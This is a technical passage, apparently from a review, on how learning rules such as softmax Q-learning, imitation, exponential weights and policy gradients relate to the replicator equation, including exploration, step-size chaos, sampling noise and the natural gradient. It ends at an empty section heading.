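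Q-learning, a standard method in computer science, leads to the same equation. The learner keeps an estimate Q_i of each action's reward and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each reward it receives. (The full method also handles environments with several states.) Garrido-Merchán credits Karl Tuyls and colleagues with the version for softmax choice, which they published in 2003. These estimates are Sato and Crutchfield's scores multiplied by α, so the temperature T corresponds to α/β. In suitable units of time,

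dx_i/dt = x_i [(u_i − ū) − T(ln x_i + H)],

where H = −Σ_j x_j ln x_j is the entropy of the learner's choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them.

For the actions paying 0.8 and 0.4, let z = ln(x/(1 − x)) be the logarithm of the odds of A. The equation becomes

dz/dt = 0.4 − Tz.

It has a single rest point at z = 0.4/T, where

x = e^(0.8/T)/(e^(0.8/T) + e^(0.4/T)).

This is the softmax of the two payoffs. With T = 0.2, the learner ends up choosing A with probability 0.88 and still chooses B 12% of the time, however long it learns. Starting from even odds, x is about 0.59 at t = 1, close to the 0.60 of the pure replicator path. By t = 10, x is 0.85, compared with 0.98 on the replicator path.

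Even in the simplest environment, where payoffs are fixed, such a learner maximises average payoff plus T times entropy rather than average payoff alone. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) show this in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*. In the example, the resting mixture scores 0.752 + 0.073 = 0.825 by this measure, while always choosing A scores 0.8. An as-if claim about this learner must include both terms, and T must come from evidence about how noisily it chooses.

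### Whether exploration is mutation

Garrido-Merchán interprets the entropy term as mutation, which brings back actions that have become rare through selection by the replicator term. Galstyan (2009) instead writes in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* that the entropy term has no direct analogue in population biology and comes from the softmax rule.

The two readings differ most clearly for an action with probability zero. Mutation can produce a type that was absent from the population. The entropy term can't, because it is multiplied by x_i, like the replicator term. It does make a very rare action grow quickly relative to its own size, since −ln x_i becomes large. At T = 0.2, the entropy term alone makes an action with probability 0.001 grow at a relative rate of about 1.4, and one with probability 0.000001 at about 2.8. States in which the learner uses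 only one action are still rest points, but a learner that starts with positive probabilities moves away from them.

Biological mutation is a good description of experimentation in the Roth–Erev rule but only a loose one of softmax learning. Under the Roth–Erev rule, a fixed share of what one action earns goes to the others, much as a fixed share of one type's offspring may belong to another type. A propensity of zero therefore becomes positive after one round.

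### How exploration changes games

When two softmax learners play each other, their rest points are quantal response equilibria, in which each player's mixture is a softmax of its payoffs against the other's mixture. These equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the temperature T goes to zero. At higher temperatures, players keep using even dominated actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the beginning, with T = 0.2, both learners cooperate about 31% of the time. Each earns about 0.37 per round, more than the 0.2 it would earn at the game's only Nash equilibrium.

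A small increase in exploration can also change which outcome the players reach. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag pays 3y − 2 more than hunting hare when the other player hunts stag with probability y. At temperature T = 0.3, two learners can remain at a rest point where each hunts stag about 94% of the time. This point disappears when T rises above about 0.32, and at T = 0.33 both end up hunting hare more than 99% of the time from any start. If T then falls again, they keep hunting hare. Kianercy and Galstyan classified all such changes for games with two players and two actions. They also found that in some games with one Nash equilibrium, learning has extra rest points over a limited range of temperatures.

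Kianercy and Galstyan prove that when two players have two actions each and the temperature is positive, the limit path always converges to a rest point. In Matching Pennies, the players would circle forever without exploration. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, exploration at T = 0.1 reduces their distance from even odds to about 28% of its previous value on each small circuit.

The convergence result doesn't extend to three actions. Sato and Crutchfield studied rock–paper–scissors with separate rewards for ties. When a tie gave one player 0.5 and the other −0.5, learners with perfect memory could move chaotically, so that tiny differences in their starting probabilities eventually led to entirely different paths. Forgetting 1% at each update did not reliably prevent chaos. When a tie gave the first player 0.5, the learners followed a repeating cycle if it gave the second player 0.025,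 but moved chaotically if it gave the second player −0.365. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins likewise note that although stochastic fictitious play succeeds in some games, many others have equilibria that a range of learning processes would fail to reach.

Forgetting can also prevent players from specialising. In *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011) simulated two learners in a game where hawk earns 1/2 − y more than dove if the opponent plays hawk with probability y. The learners updated their scores after batches of N rounds. With perfect memory, random differences between them grew at rate β/4 near the even mixture, and they ended up as one hawk and one dove. Larger batches delayed this only slightly, because the time grew with the logarithm of N. Forgetting subtracts α from the growth rate, so the even mixture becomes stable once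 α exceeds β/4.

### Why ordinary Q-learning leaves the path

The derivation above applies to a learner that updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so the expected change in Q_i is αx_i(u_i − Q_i). It therefore corrects its estimates for common actions faster than those for rare ones.

This matters because learners with different estimates can have the same choice probabilities. Suppose T = 0.2 and actions A and B give rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, as before. A learner with estimates of 1.0 for A and 0.7 for B chooses A with probability 0.82. So does a learner with estimates of 0.5 and 0.2, because choice depends only on the difference between the estimates, which is 0.3 in both cases. The equation predicts that both learners' probability of choosing A will move towards 0.88.

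The optimistic learner initially moves the other way. It often takes A and corrects that estimate downwards, but seldom takes B, so B's estimate remains too high. On average, the gap shrinks by 0.109α in the next round. For the pessimistic learner, the gap grows by 0.209α, about twice the predicted 0.1α. No equation in the choice probabilities alone can describe both learners. With fixed payoffs, they still end up at the same softmax because all their estimates eventually become correct, so the error is in the predicted path.

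Michael Kaisers and Tuyls fixed this in 2010 with frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which divides the step for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. An action with probability 0.1 then gets a tenth as many updates, each ten times as large. The expected change in Q_i becomes α(u_i − Q_i), as the derivation requires. *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) compares the resulting two-action equation with the one for Cross's rule. The two differ only in the scaling of payoffs and the term containing the log odds.

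The repair can make the estimates for rare actions overshoot. If α is 0.01 and an action has probability 0.001, the adjusted step is 10, and the new estimate overshoots the reward by nine times the previous error. The learner must use a smaller α or limit the adjustment, and limiting it makes the equation only approximate again for very rare actions. Low temperatures cause a related problem, because a small change in an estimate then has a large effect on choice. In simulations with a continuous range of actions, Galstyan found that lower temperatures required smaller learning rates to reproduce the predicted behaviour.

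### Many learners at once

Börgers and Sarin compared one learner to a population. In *Reinforcement learning in population games*, Lahkar and Seymour (2013) instead studied a large population of learners who all use Cross's rule but each have their own mixed strategy. They derived what they call the replicator continuity equation, which describes the whole distribution of mixed strategies in the population.

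With two actions, let p(x, t) be the density of learners who choose A with probability x at time t. Each learner moves along the replicator path at a speed of x(1 − x)(u_A − u_B). Learners change their strategies but do not enter or leave the population, so the density moves like a fluid:

∂p/∂t = −∂/∂x [p x(1 − x)(u_A − u_B)].

If everyone starts with the same strategy, everyone moves together and the replicator equation describes them all. Otherwise, the average learner departs from it. Writing m for the average probability of A and averaging the speeds gives

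dm/dt = (u_A − u_B)[m(1 − m) − V],

where V is the variance of the learners' probabilities. The replicator equation applied to the average would omit V. The more the learners differ, the more slowly their average changes.

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) uses an example in which defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating. If every learner starts with a 0.5 probability of defecting, the average probability initially rises at a rate of 0.125 per unit of time and reaches 0.88 after four units. If half the learners start at 0.1 and half at 0.9, the average also starts at 0.5, but it initially rises at a rate of only 0.045 and reaches 0.72 after four units.

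In the extreme case, half the learners always defect and half always cooperate. V is then 0.25 and nothing changes, because no learner ever tries the other action. A biological population with the same split would evolve at the full replicator rate, since defectors would leave more offspring. The replicator equation fits a single learner's mixture of actions and a population of fixed types, but it doesn't generally fit a population of learners.

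Differences between learners can also persist at an equilibrium. In a population playing the hawk–dove game, both actions have the same expected payoff once the average probability of hawk is one half. Each learner's probability of playing hawk then stops changing in the limit, whether it is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

With three actions, differences among learners can change the direction in which the average choice probabilities move, as well as their speed. Suppose actions A, B and C give rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Half the learners always choose B, and the rest choose A and C equally often. The population's average probabilities of choosing A, B and C are therefore 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Applied to these averages, the replicator equation predicts that B's probability will grow at a rate of 0.0375. Its actual growth rate is zero, because half the learners always choose B and the others never do.

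Hu and colleagues extended the method to other learning rules, and its predictions were a good fit to the averages from 100 simulations of 1,000 agents each. In a game where a computer system becomes more valuable as more people use it, Cross learners who started just short of the critical mass for Macs all ended up with Windows, while the outcome for Q-learners depended less on where they started. For Q-learners, however, the equation has to track the distribution of reward estimates, because action probabilities alone don't determine what happens next. In *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, Hu, Leung and colleagues therefore found the replicator model of Q-learning inappropriate for populations and replaced it with a continuity equation.

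Their method assumes that all agents use the same rule and that agents with the same estimates or probabilities receive the same reward. It also leaves out the randomness of individual steps. With a finite step size, this randomness makes the choice probabilities of initially identical Cross learners differ after one round.

### When play changes the environment

In a stochastic game, the players' actions affect their immediate payoffs and the state they play in next. A learner needs a separate mixed strategy for each state and must also consider the later consequences of its actions. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) analyses learners with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, discounting future rewards by a factor of γ per round. The actor slowly shifts the choice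 probabilities towards actions with higher estimates.

If the critic learns much faster than the actor, its estimates are nearly correct for the current strategies. Each state then has its own replicator equation, with long-run values in place of payoffs, plus an entropy term whose strength η plays the role of the temperature T. An old advantage's influence on the learner's preferences fades over a time of about 1/η. The entropy term is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from uniform choice, and similar penalties keep a language model near its starting point during training.

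One example is a two-state version of Matching Pennies in which the players swap roles between states, and the state changes whenever the first player chooses heads. Without exploration, the strategies of players who care only about immediate rewards move in closed loops. When the discount factor γ is 0.95, the strategies follow chaotic paths, and starting probabilities that differ by 0.001 lead to clearly different paths. With exploration (η = 0.1) and the same γ, all ten randomly chosen starts led to both players choosing heads and tails with equal probability.

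The other example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defection damages the environment. Mutual cooperation pays each player 4. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator −1, and if both defect they get nothing. After any defection, the environment becomes degraded and pays nothing. It recovers with a probability of 0.05 per round. With γ = 0.9, the loss of future income can outweigh the immediate gain of 1 from defecting, but only if the other player is likely to cooperate too. When both cooperate with the same probability x, the long-run advantage of cooperating is

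−1 + 2.483x²/(0.721 − 0.621x²),

which is positive when x is above 0.48. At a rest point it equals η times the log odds of cooperating. The table gives the stable solutions for the four exploration rates that the paper illustrates.

| Exploration rate η | Stable probabilities of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 and nearly 1 |
| 1.5 | Nearly 1 |
| 3 | 0.52 and nearly 1 |
| 5.5 | 0.51 |

At η = 0.5, about half of all starting strategies lead to cooperation, and the rest lead to the state where players mostly defect. At η = 1.5, every starting strategy that gives each action a positive probability leads to cooperation. Exploration weakens the learners' preference for defecting until they cooperate often enough that the future rewards from a healthy environment favor cooperation.

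More exploration undoes this benefit. At η = 5.5, the players cooperate about half the time, but both must cooperate in the same round to avoid damage. The environment is healthy in only about 6% of rounds, and each player earns about 0.13 per round, compared with nearly 4 at η = 1.5.

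## Processes that share the limit but behave differently at larger steps, 2009–2024

Exploration and forgetting change the limit a learner follows, but even processes with the same limit can behave differently when their steps are not small. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) compared three processes that all approach the replicator equation: reproduction within a species, imitation of people who earn more, and exponential weights, a learning rule from computer science.

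### Three routes to one equation

In the reproduction process, each individual of type i leaves δu_i additional individuals per round, where δ is the length of a round and payoffs are never negative. The number of type i is multiplied by 1 + δu_i and the whole population by 1 + δū, so

new x_i = x_i (1 + δu_i)/(1 + δū).

Subtracting x_i gives a change of x_i (u_i − ū) times δ/(1 + δū). Dividing by δ and letting δ go to zero leaves the replicator equation.

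In the imitation process, which Falniowski and Mertikopoulos credit to Dirk Helbing, each person sometimes looks at a randomly chosen other person. If the other earns more, the first person copies them with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Whichever of actions i and j pays more, the net flow from j to i in a round is δx_i x_j (u_i − u_j). Adding this up over all j gives

new x_i = x_i + δx_i (u_i − ū).

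This supplies what Taylor and Jonker left out when they suggested that strategies might spread because individuals switch. The net change is the same even if people don't see what others earn. Suppose each person becomes dissatisfied with probability δ(c − u_i), where c is a constant, and then copies someone at random. Action i loses δx_i (c − u_i) and gains δx_i (c − ū), for a net change of δx_i (u_i − ū). Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson studied imitation driven by dissatisfaction in 1997.

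Under exponential weights, each action has a score, which rises by δu_i every round whether or not anyone chose the action. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its score, so

new x_i = x_i e^(δu_i) / Σ_j x_j e^(δu_j).

The logarithm of x_i/x_k therefore rises by δ(u_i − u_k) per round. In the limit, ln x_i grows at a rate of u_i minus a quantity that is the same for all actions. The probabilities add up to 1, so that quantity must be ū, which gives the replicator equation again.

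The three formulas agree to first order in δ but differ at second order. In the table, V is the share-weighted variance of the payoffs.

| Process | Term of order δ² in the change of x_i |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | −δ² x_i ū(u_i − ū) |
| Imitation | None |
| Exponential weights | ½δ² x_i [(u_i − ū)² − V] |

With fixed payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4 and even starting odds, one step of δ = 1 raises the better action's share to 0.563 under reproduction, 0.600 under imitation and 0.599 under exponential weights. Reproduction applies growth once per step, like simple interest, while exponential weights compounds it continuously. The replicator path also reaches 0.599 at t = 1. When payoffs are fixed, exponential weights stays exactly on this path at any step size, because the log odds grow at the same constant rate on both.

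### Two roads

Payoffs are not fixed when people get in one another's way. Suppose a large population chooses between two roads. If a share x takes road 1, that road pays u_1 = 1 − x and road 2 pays u_2 = x, so each road is better when fewer people use it. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x),

and from any starting point where both roads are in use, the path leads to x = 1/2, the equilibrium.

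To see what happens with larger steps, let e be a small deviation of x from 1/2. Road 1 then pays 2e less than road 2, and x(1 − x) is about 1/4. Under both imitation and exponential weights,

new e ≈ (1 − δ/2) e.

If δ is above 2, the population overshoots the equilibrium. If δ is above 4, it overshoots by more than its original distance from the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is unstable. With exponential weights and a step of 4, a payoff advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of choosing a road by about 7.4 in one round.

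Under reproduction, the new deviation is about e/(1 + δ/2), which is always smaller than e and on the same side. This process converges from any mixed start at any step size because both types have the same number of births. In a population of N, the Nx members of road 1's type each leave δ(1 − x) offspring, and the N(1 − x) members of road 2's type each leave δx, so each type has δNx(1 − x) births. The difference between their numbers stays constant while the population grows, so their shares approach equality.

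The table follows the share on road 1 with δ = 5.

| Round | Reproduction | Imitation | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.360 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.508 | 0.683 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.502 | 0.287 | 0.240 |
| Long run | 0.5 | Alternates between 0.276 and 0.724 | Alternates between 0.145 and 0.855 |

Under exponential weights, everyone reacts to congestion on one road at the same time and congests the other. The long-run average payoff is 0.25, half the equilibrium payoff. With δ = 20, nearly the whole population switches roads every round and gets a payoff close to zero. The share on road 1 still averages 1/2 over time, so an observer who recorded only average traffic would think the population had reached equilibrium.

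### From cycles to chaos

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied every game of this form, with u_1 = a(1 − x) and u_2 = bx for positive a and b. The equilibrium share on road 1 is p = a/(a + b), and the replicator path always leads to it.

Reproduction converges to p at every step size. (The two types' births are now always in the ratio a to b, so the shares approach the same ratio.) Imitation and exponential weights converge from every mixed start as long as δ is at most 2/a + 2/b. What happens beyond that depends on the process and on p:

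- Imitation requires steps small enough to keep the shares between 0 and 1. If p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, it converges at all such steps. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the equilibrium is unstable for the larger steps. If p is between about 0.444 and 0.556, the largest steps produce chaos.
- Exponential weights becomes chaotic at large enough steps for every p except 1/2. In the symmetric case, it alternates between two states however large the step, except from a countable set of starting points.

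Chaos here is meant in the sense that Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke introduced in 1975. A process is Li–Yorke chaotic if there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together infinitely often, but also move more than some fixed distance apart infinitely often. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous process on an interval is chaotic in this sense whenever it has a cycle of period three. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's proofs rely on finding such cycles.

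In the symmetric two-road game, we can solve imitation exactly at δ = 8, the largest step that keeps the shares between 0 and 1. If we write the share on road 1 as x = (1 + cos φ)/2, each round triples the angle φ. Two populations whose angles start a thousandth of a degree apart are 177 degrees apart after eleven rounds. The shares 0.985, 0.874 and 0.216 form a cycle of period three. Exponential weights with δ = 8 is more predictable in the same game, because it alternates between two states.

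A small asymmetry removes this difference in kind, but chaos still requires much larger steps under exponential weights than under imitation. With a = 0.9 and b = 1.1, both processes lose stability when δ passes about 4.04. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's calculations, rescaled to these payoffs, give a cycle of period three at δ = 6.25 under imitation, but not until about δ = 28 under exponential weights.

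Cycles and chaos cannot occur in the continuous limit of a two-action game with one population. The state moves along a line, and the replicator equation gives only one direction of motion at each state, so a path cannot turn back through states it has already left. But Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez found chaos with two strategies in one discrete version of the equation, in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time* (2011). They recall that for the continuous version, Brian Skyrms ruled out chaos with three strategies and found examples with four.

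A process can be chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense even if most of its paths settle into a regular cycle, because the uncountable set of starting points in the definition can have zero length. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's diagrams for imitation show an attracting cycle of period three over whole ranges of step sizes.

The result for imitation also depends on how people meet. If each person meets only one other per round, the probability of copying them is δ times the payoff difference, which cannot exceed 1. In the symmetric game the difference can be as large as 1, so δ is at most 1, and stability fails only at 4. The same argument rules out instability for every a and b. Larger steps require people to have several chances to switch before anyone updates their traffic information. Cross's rule has the same expected motion as imitation and a similar limit on its step size, so its long-run failures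 come from chance and lock-in rather than this kind of overshooting.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos conclude from their results that the biological foundations of the replicator equation are at odds with its foundations in economics and computer science. But they point out that the reproduction formula is identical to linear multiplicative weights, a known learning algorithm. Conversely, exponential weights describes a species whose newborns start reproducing at once, at growth rates fixed at the beginning of each round. Stability therefore depends on the formula and step size, whether or not the process is biological.

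Reproduction can also be unstable. It succeeds on the two roads because the ratio of births is fixed, which is special to these games. In Taylor and Jonker's version of rock–paper–scissors, reproduction in separate generations moves away from an equilibrium that the continuous path approaches.

These findings are compatible with the theorems about small steps, which cover only a fixed period. In the two-road game, all three processes also reach the same long-run outcome as the limit when δ is below 4. Above 4 they can behave in opposite ways, although the replicator path converges from every mixed start. Having the replicator equation as its limit therefore doesn't determine a process's long-run behaviour at a particular step size.

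### What survives at larger steps

One remedy is to shrink the steps over time. In *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014) studied many populations that share a road network, each with its own set of routes. They proved that exponential weights converges to the set of equilibria if the steps go to zero slowly enough. In the two-road game, the swings die out after the steps fall below 4. For the broader class of rules whose average loss relative to the best fixed choice goes to zero, they proved only that play averaged over time converges to equilibrium. Actual play may still never reach equilibrium, as with the alternating traffic.

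Other properties of the replicator equation do not need small steps. To see which, it helps to view exponential weights as a maximisation problem, as *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, by Mertikopoulos and William Sandholm, does. In each round, the learner chooses the probabilities x that maximise

Σ x_i y_i − Σ x_i ln x_i,

where y_i is the score of action i. The first sum is the expected score. The second is a penalty for concentrating on few actions, and adding such a penalty is called regularisation. At the maximum, y_i − ln x_i is the same for every action, so x_i is proportional to e^(y_i).

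The penalty is the same entropy term that kept poor actions in use when learners forgot. Here it does not keep them in use, because the scores accumulate without limit while the penalty stays bounded.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm replaced this penalty with a wide range of others and examined which results about the replicator equation still hold in continuous time. Dominated actions still die out, including those that become dominated only after other dominated actions are removed. If a path that starts with every action in use converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Strict equilibria attract nearby paths, and in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the time average of play converges to equilibrium.

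The choice of penalty affects speed. With the penalty ½Σ x_i², payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4, and scores that start at zero, the probability of the better action is 0.5 + 0.2t, so the learner stops choosing the worse action at t = 2.5. Under exponential weights, the worse action still has a probability of 0.27 at that time, and its probability never reaches zero. A learner with the quadratic penalty can also return to an action it has stopped choosing, because it still keeps a score for that action.

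Some of these results extend to exponential weights with steps of any size. If action k's payoff always exceeds action i's by at least c > 0, then ln(x_i/x_k) falls by at least δc every round, so action i dies out even if the rest of play is chaotic. Reproduction and imitation also eliminate such actions.

However, when an action is dominated by a mixture but not by any single action, reproduction with large steps may still favour it. Suppose that A and B have payoffs of 1 and 0 in one round, then 0 and 1 in the next, and so on, while D always has a payoff of 0.45. An even mixture of A and B gets 0.5 in every round, so it dominates D. With δ = 1, reproduction over two rounds multiplies the number of D by 1.45² = 2.10 and the numbers of A and B by only 2 × 1 = 2, so D takes over. With δ = 0.1, the factors are 1.092 and 1.1, so D dies out. Under exponential weights, D dies out at any step size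 because only the sum of an action's payoffs matters.

### Noise from small batches of play

The players so far have known each action's average payoff, but two people playing each other have to estimate it from the moves they see. Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, studied players who watch N rounds before each update. For each action, they calculate the average payoff it would have earned against the opponent's moves in those rounds and add it to the action's score. They then choose by softmax. When N is infinite and players forget nothing, this is exponential weights with step size Γ, the sensitivity of choice to the scores.

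In rock–paper–scissors, two players who start with the same probabilities follow a closed loop in the continuous limit, but they spiral outwards when their steps are finite, even if N is infinite. Near the even mixture, each update multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + Γ²/3). With Γ = 0.1, the distance grows by about 20% on each circuit of roughly 109 updates. The factor exceeds 1 for every positive Γ, so smaller steps slow the drift towards the edges but don't prevent it. Sampling errors at finite N speed up the drift.

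If the players forget a little at each update, the even mixture can become stable. With Γ = 0.1, forgetting about 0.17% per update is enough when N is infinite. When Galla set the rate at 1%, the noise-free path spiralled into the even mixture, but players who watched only ten rounds per update kept cycling around it. Sampling errors repeatedly push them away and they spiral around the equilibrium as they return, which sustains cycles that would die out without noise.

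The fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so players must watch a hundred times as many rounds to make them ten times smaller. Galla found this scaling in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) also reports it. Averaging over many players can hide the fluctuations entirely. In Galla's Prisoner's Dilemma with N = 10, the mean of 1,000 runs matched the noise-free path, although individual runs wandered around it.

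*Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) examined the lagging anchor rule, which was designed to converge. The rule pulls each player towards a slowly moving average of its own past strategies. In Matching Pennies and rock–paper–scissors, players could still cycle persistently around the equilibrium when they had to infer the opponent's strategy from a sample of moves.

How long learners stay near an equilibrium depends mainly on whether it is stable without noise. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues started their hawk–dove learners at the even mixture and measured the escape time, the number of updates the learners took to move a given distance from it. Without forgetting, the mixture is unstable and larger batches delay escape only slightly. Their approximation gives about 1,400 updates before the two learners' hawk probabilities differ by 0.14 with a batch size of N = 10,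 and about 2,300 with N = 1,000, for a softmax sensitivity of 0.01.

When forgetting made the mixture stable, escape required an unlikely run of sampling errors in the same direction, and the expected escape time grew exponentially with N. In rock–paper–scissors, on the border between the two cases, the escape time was roughly proportional to N.

N acts much like the number of individuals in a finite population, but Realpe-Gomez and colleagues found a difference in fixation, the permanent loss of all but one strategy. A single finite population of hawks and doves eventually fixates by chance, even though the replicator equation leads to an even mixture, and the average time to fixation grows exponentially with population size. The learners came to use pure strategies only when the noise-free process also led to them. Noise only broke the symmetry between players who had started out identical.

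The same happened in a network game where ten players each had three neighbours and preferred to contribute only if no neighbour did. When all ten started with identical probabilities, the limit path took them to the same mixed strategy, but learners with N = 10 all ended up with pure strategies. Without any noise, differences of less than 0.001 in the starting probabilities had a similar effect on the replicator path.

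These learners score every action, including those they didn't take, so an accidental run of one action does not reinforce that action and lock them into it, as it can under Cross's rule.

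## Policy-gradient training and the replicator equation, 2019–2026

Most neural networks that learn from rewards use policy gradients, methods that adjust a network's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. The simplest version replaces the network with a table of adjustable scores, one for each action, and the learner turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. Exponential weights also uses this formula, and its limit is the replicator equation. The usual policy gradient has a different limit, but a variant called the natural gradient follows the replicator equation exactly.

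### Why the ordinary gradient is slow with rare actions

Let y_i be the score of action i, so that x_i is proportional to e^(y_i). If y_i rises slightly, x_i rises at the rate x_i(1 − x_i) and every other x_j falls at the rate x_i x_j. The average reward ū therefore changes at the rate

x_i(1 − x_i)u_i − Σ_{j≠i} x_i x_j u_j = x_i (u_i − ū).

The softmax policy gradient moves each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward, so

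dy_i/dt = x_i (u_i − ū).

The right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation, but here it gives the change in a score, not in a probability. The same is true of single steps of REINFORCE, the basic method for estimating this gradient from experience. A learner who chooses action k and receives a reward u changes the score y_k by θu(1 − x_k) and every other score y_j by −θu x_j. Cross's rule makes the same changes to the probabilities.

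Any movement of the scores changes the probabilities by dx_i/dt = x_i (dy_i/dt − Σ_j x_j dy_j/dt). Substituting the gradient gives

dx_i/dt = x_i [x_i (u_i − ū) − Σ_j x_j² (u_j − ū)].

With two actions, A and B, and x for the probability of A, this simplifies to

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)² (u_A − u_B),

compared with x(1 − x)(u_A − u_B) under the replicator equation. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and A starts at a probability of 0.01. The replicator equation raises that probability at a rate of 0.0099, and the ordinary gradient at about 0.0002, some fifty times slower. A then needs 54 units of time to reach even odds, compared with 4.6 under the replicator equation. A larger step size cannot remove the difference, because at even odds the ordinary gradient is only half as fast.

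The delay arises because the factor x_i appears twice. A rare action's score has little influence on the average reward, so the gradient barely changes it. That small change in the score then has little effect on the action's probability, again because the action is rare.

With two actions, the ordinary gradient at least moves in the same direction as the replicator equation, but with three it may not. For example, the earlier learner's actions pay 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 and have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Under the replicator equation, the best action's probability grows faster relative to its size than the middle action's (0.48 against 0.28). Under the ordinary gradient it grows more slowly (0.10 against 0.13), so the best action falls further behind the middle one.

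### The natural gradient gives the equation exactly

A gradient is the direction that raises the reward most for a small step of a given length, so it depends on how we measure length. The ordinary gradient measures the change in the scores. The natural gradient measures the change in the probabilities, using the Fisher–Shahshahani metric, in which a small change v has the squared length

Σ_i v_i²/x_i.

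Under the metric, moving 0.001 of probability between two actions is about five times as long a step when one of them has a probability of 0.01 as when both have 0.5. This fits the metric's statistical meaning, because an observer would need to see fewer of the learner's choices to notice the change in the first case.

To find the natural gradient, we look for the v that raises the average reward most, at the rate Σ v_i u_i, among all changes of one fixed length that add up to zero. By the usual method of Lagrange multipliers, v_i/x_i must be proportional to u_i − c, with the same constant c for every action. So v_i is proportional to x_i (u_i − c). The changes add up to zero only if c = ū, and this leaves

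dx_i/dt = x_i (u_i − ū).

In terms of the scores, the natural gradient is dy_i/dt = u_i − ū, without the factor x_i that slows the ordinary gradient. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, credit Sham Kakade (2001) with the method and note that it can be viewed as a special case of mirror descent. Each step of mirror descent maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q_i ln(q_i/x_i) for new probabilities q, the step is one round of exponential weights.

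### Neural Replicator Dynamics

A network has no table of scores. It computes them from weights that it uses for every action and every situation. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, carried the replicator equation over to this case by changing one line of the policy-gradient method. The ordinary method changes the weights by

Σ_i (u_i − ū) ∇x_i,

where ∇x_i lists how strongly each weight affects the probability of action i. Hennes and colleagues replaced ∇x_i with ∇y_i, the effect on the score. The change skips the softmax step in the calculation and removes the extra factor x_i. For a table of scores, the new rule is exactly exponential weights.

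They illustrated the problem with Matching Pennies against an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Over 100 rounds, always showing tails would earn 20. Exponential weights learns heads, then takes another 40 rounds to undo the lead heads has built up. It wins about 40, loses about 40 and wins the last 20, so it also earns nearly 20. Its regret, meaning its shortfall against the best fixed action, stays about the same however long the game.

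The softmax policy gradient does worse, and much worse if the learner also has a third action that always loses. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. By the time the opponent switches, the learner shows tails so rarely that the score of tails hardly rises. The score of heads hardly falls either, because the learner nearly always shows heads, which makes the average reward almost the same as the reward for heads.

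The main tests used rock–paper–scissors and three small card games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, a bidding game. Hennes and colleagues added up how much each player could gain by switching to a best reply, a total that is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In a version of rock–paper–scissors whose payoffs changed every 1,000 iterations, the new rule brought the time-averaged strategies closer to equilibrium in each phase, while the policy gradient's progress levelled off. In Leduc poker with a table of scores, the new rule came closer to equilibrium than the policy gradient, and faster.

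The card-game experiments reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 iterations and trained 40 neural networks with each method. The new rule approached equilibrium faster in all three games and ended closer to it. These results support the explanation about rare actions, because every test required learners to return to actions they had abandoned. But the new rule was compared only with the plain policy gradient, and the largest game had 2,124 distinct situations for a player. The networks also learned with an added entropy term, so they followed a perturbed replicator equation.

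*OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on learning in games, included the method. Theorists have continued to study the ordinary gradient. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that evolutionarily stable strategies are also stable under the softmax policy gradient in symmetric games. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) applied the two-action formula to a population of learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. With random partners, all the learners end up defecting.

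Cooperation can spread if a pair stays together only after both have cooperated. Let b be the gain from having a cooperative partner and c the cost of cooperating. In two-round episodes, the total advantage of cooperating is b times the variance of the learners' cooperation probabilities, minus 2c. The variance of probabilities is at most 0.25, so the advantage can be positive only if b exceeds 8c. If the learners were all alike, a new partner would be as cooperative as the old one, and cooperating would bring no benefit. Switching to the natural gradient would change how fast each learner responds to this advantage, but not its sign.

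### Group-relative policy optimisation

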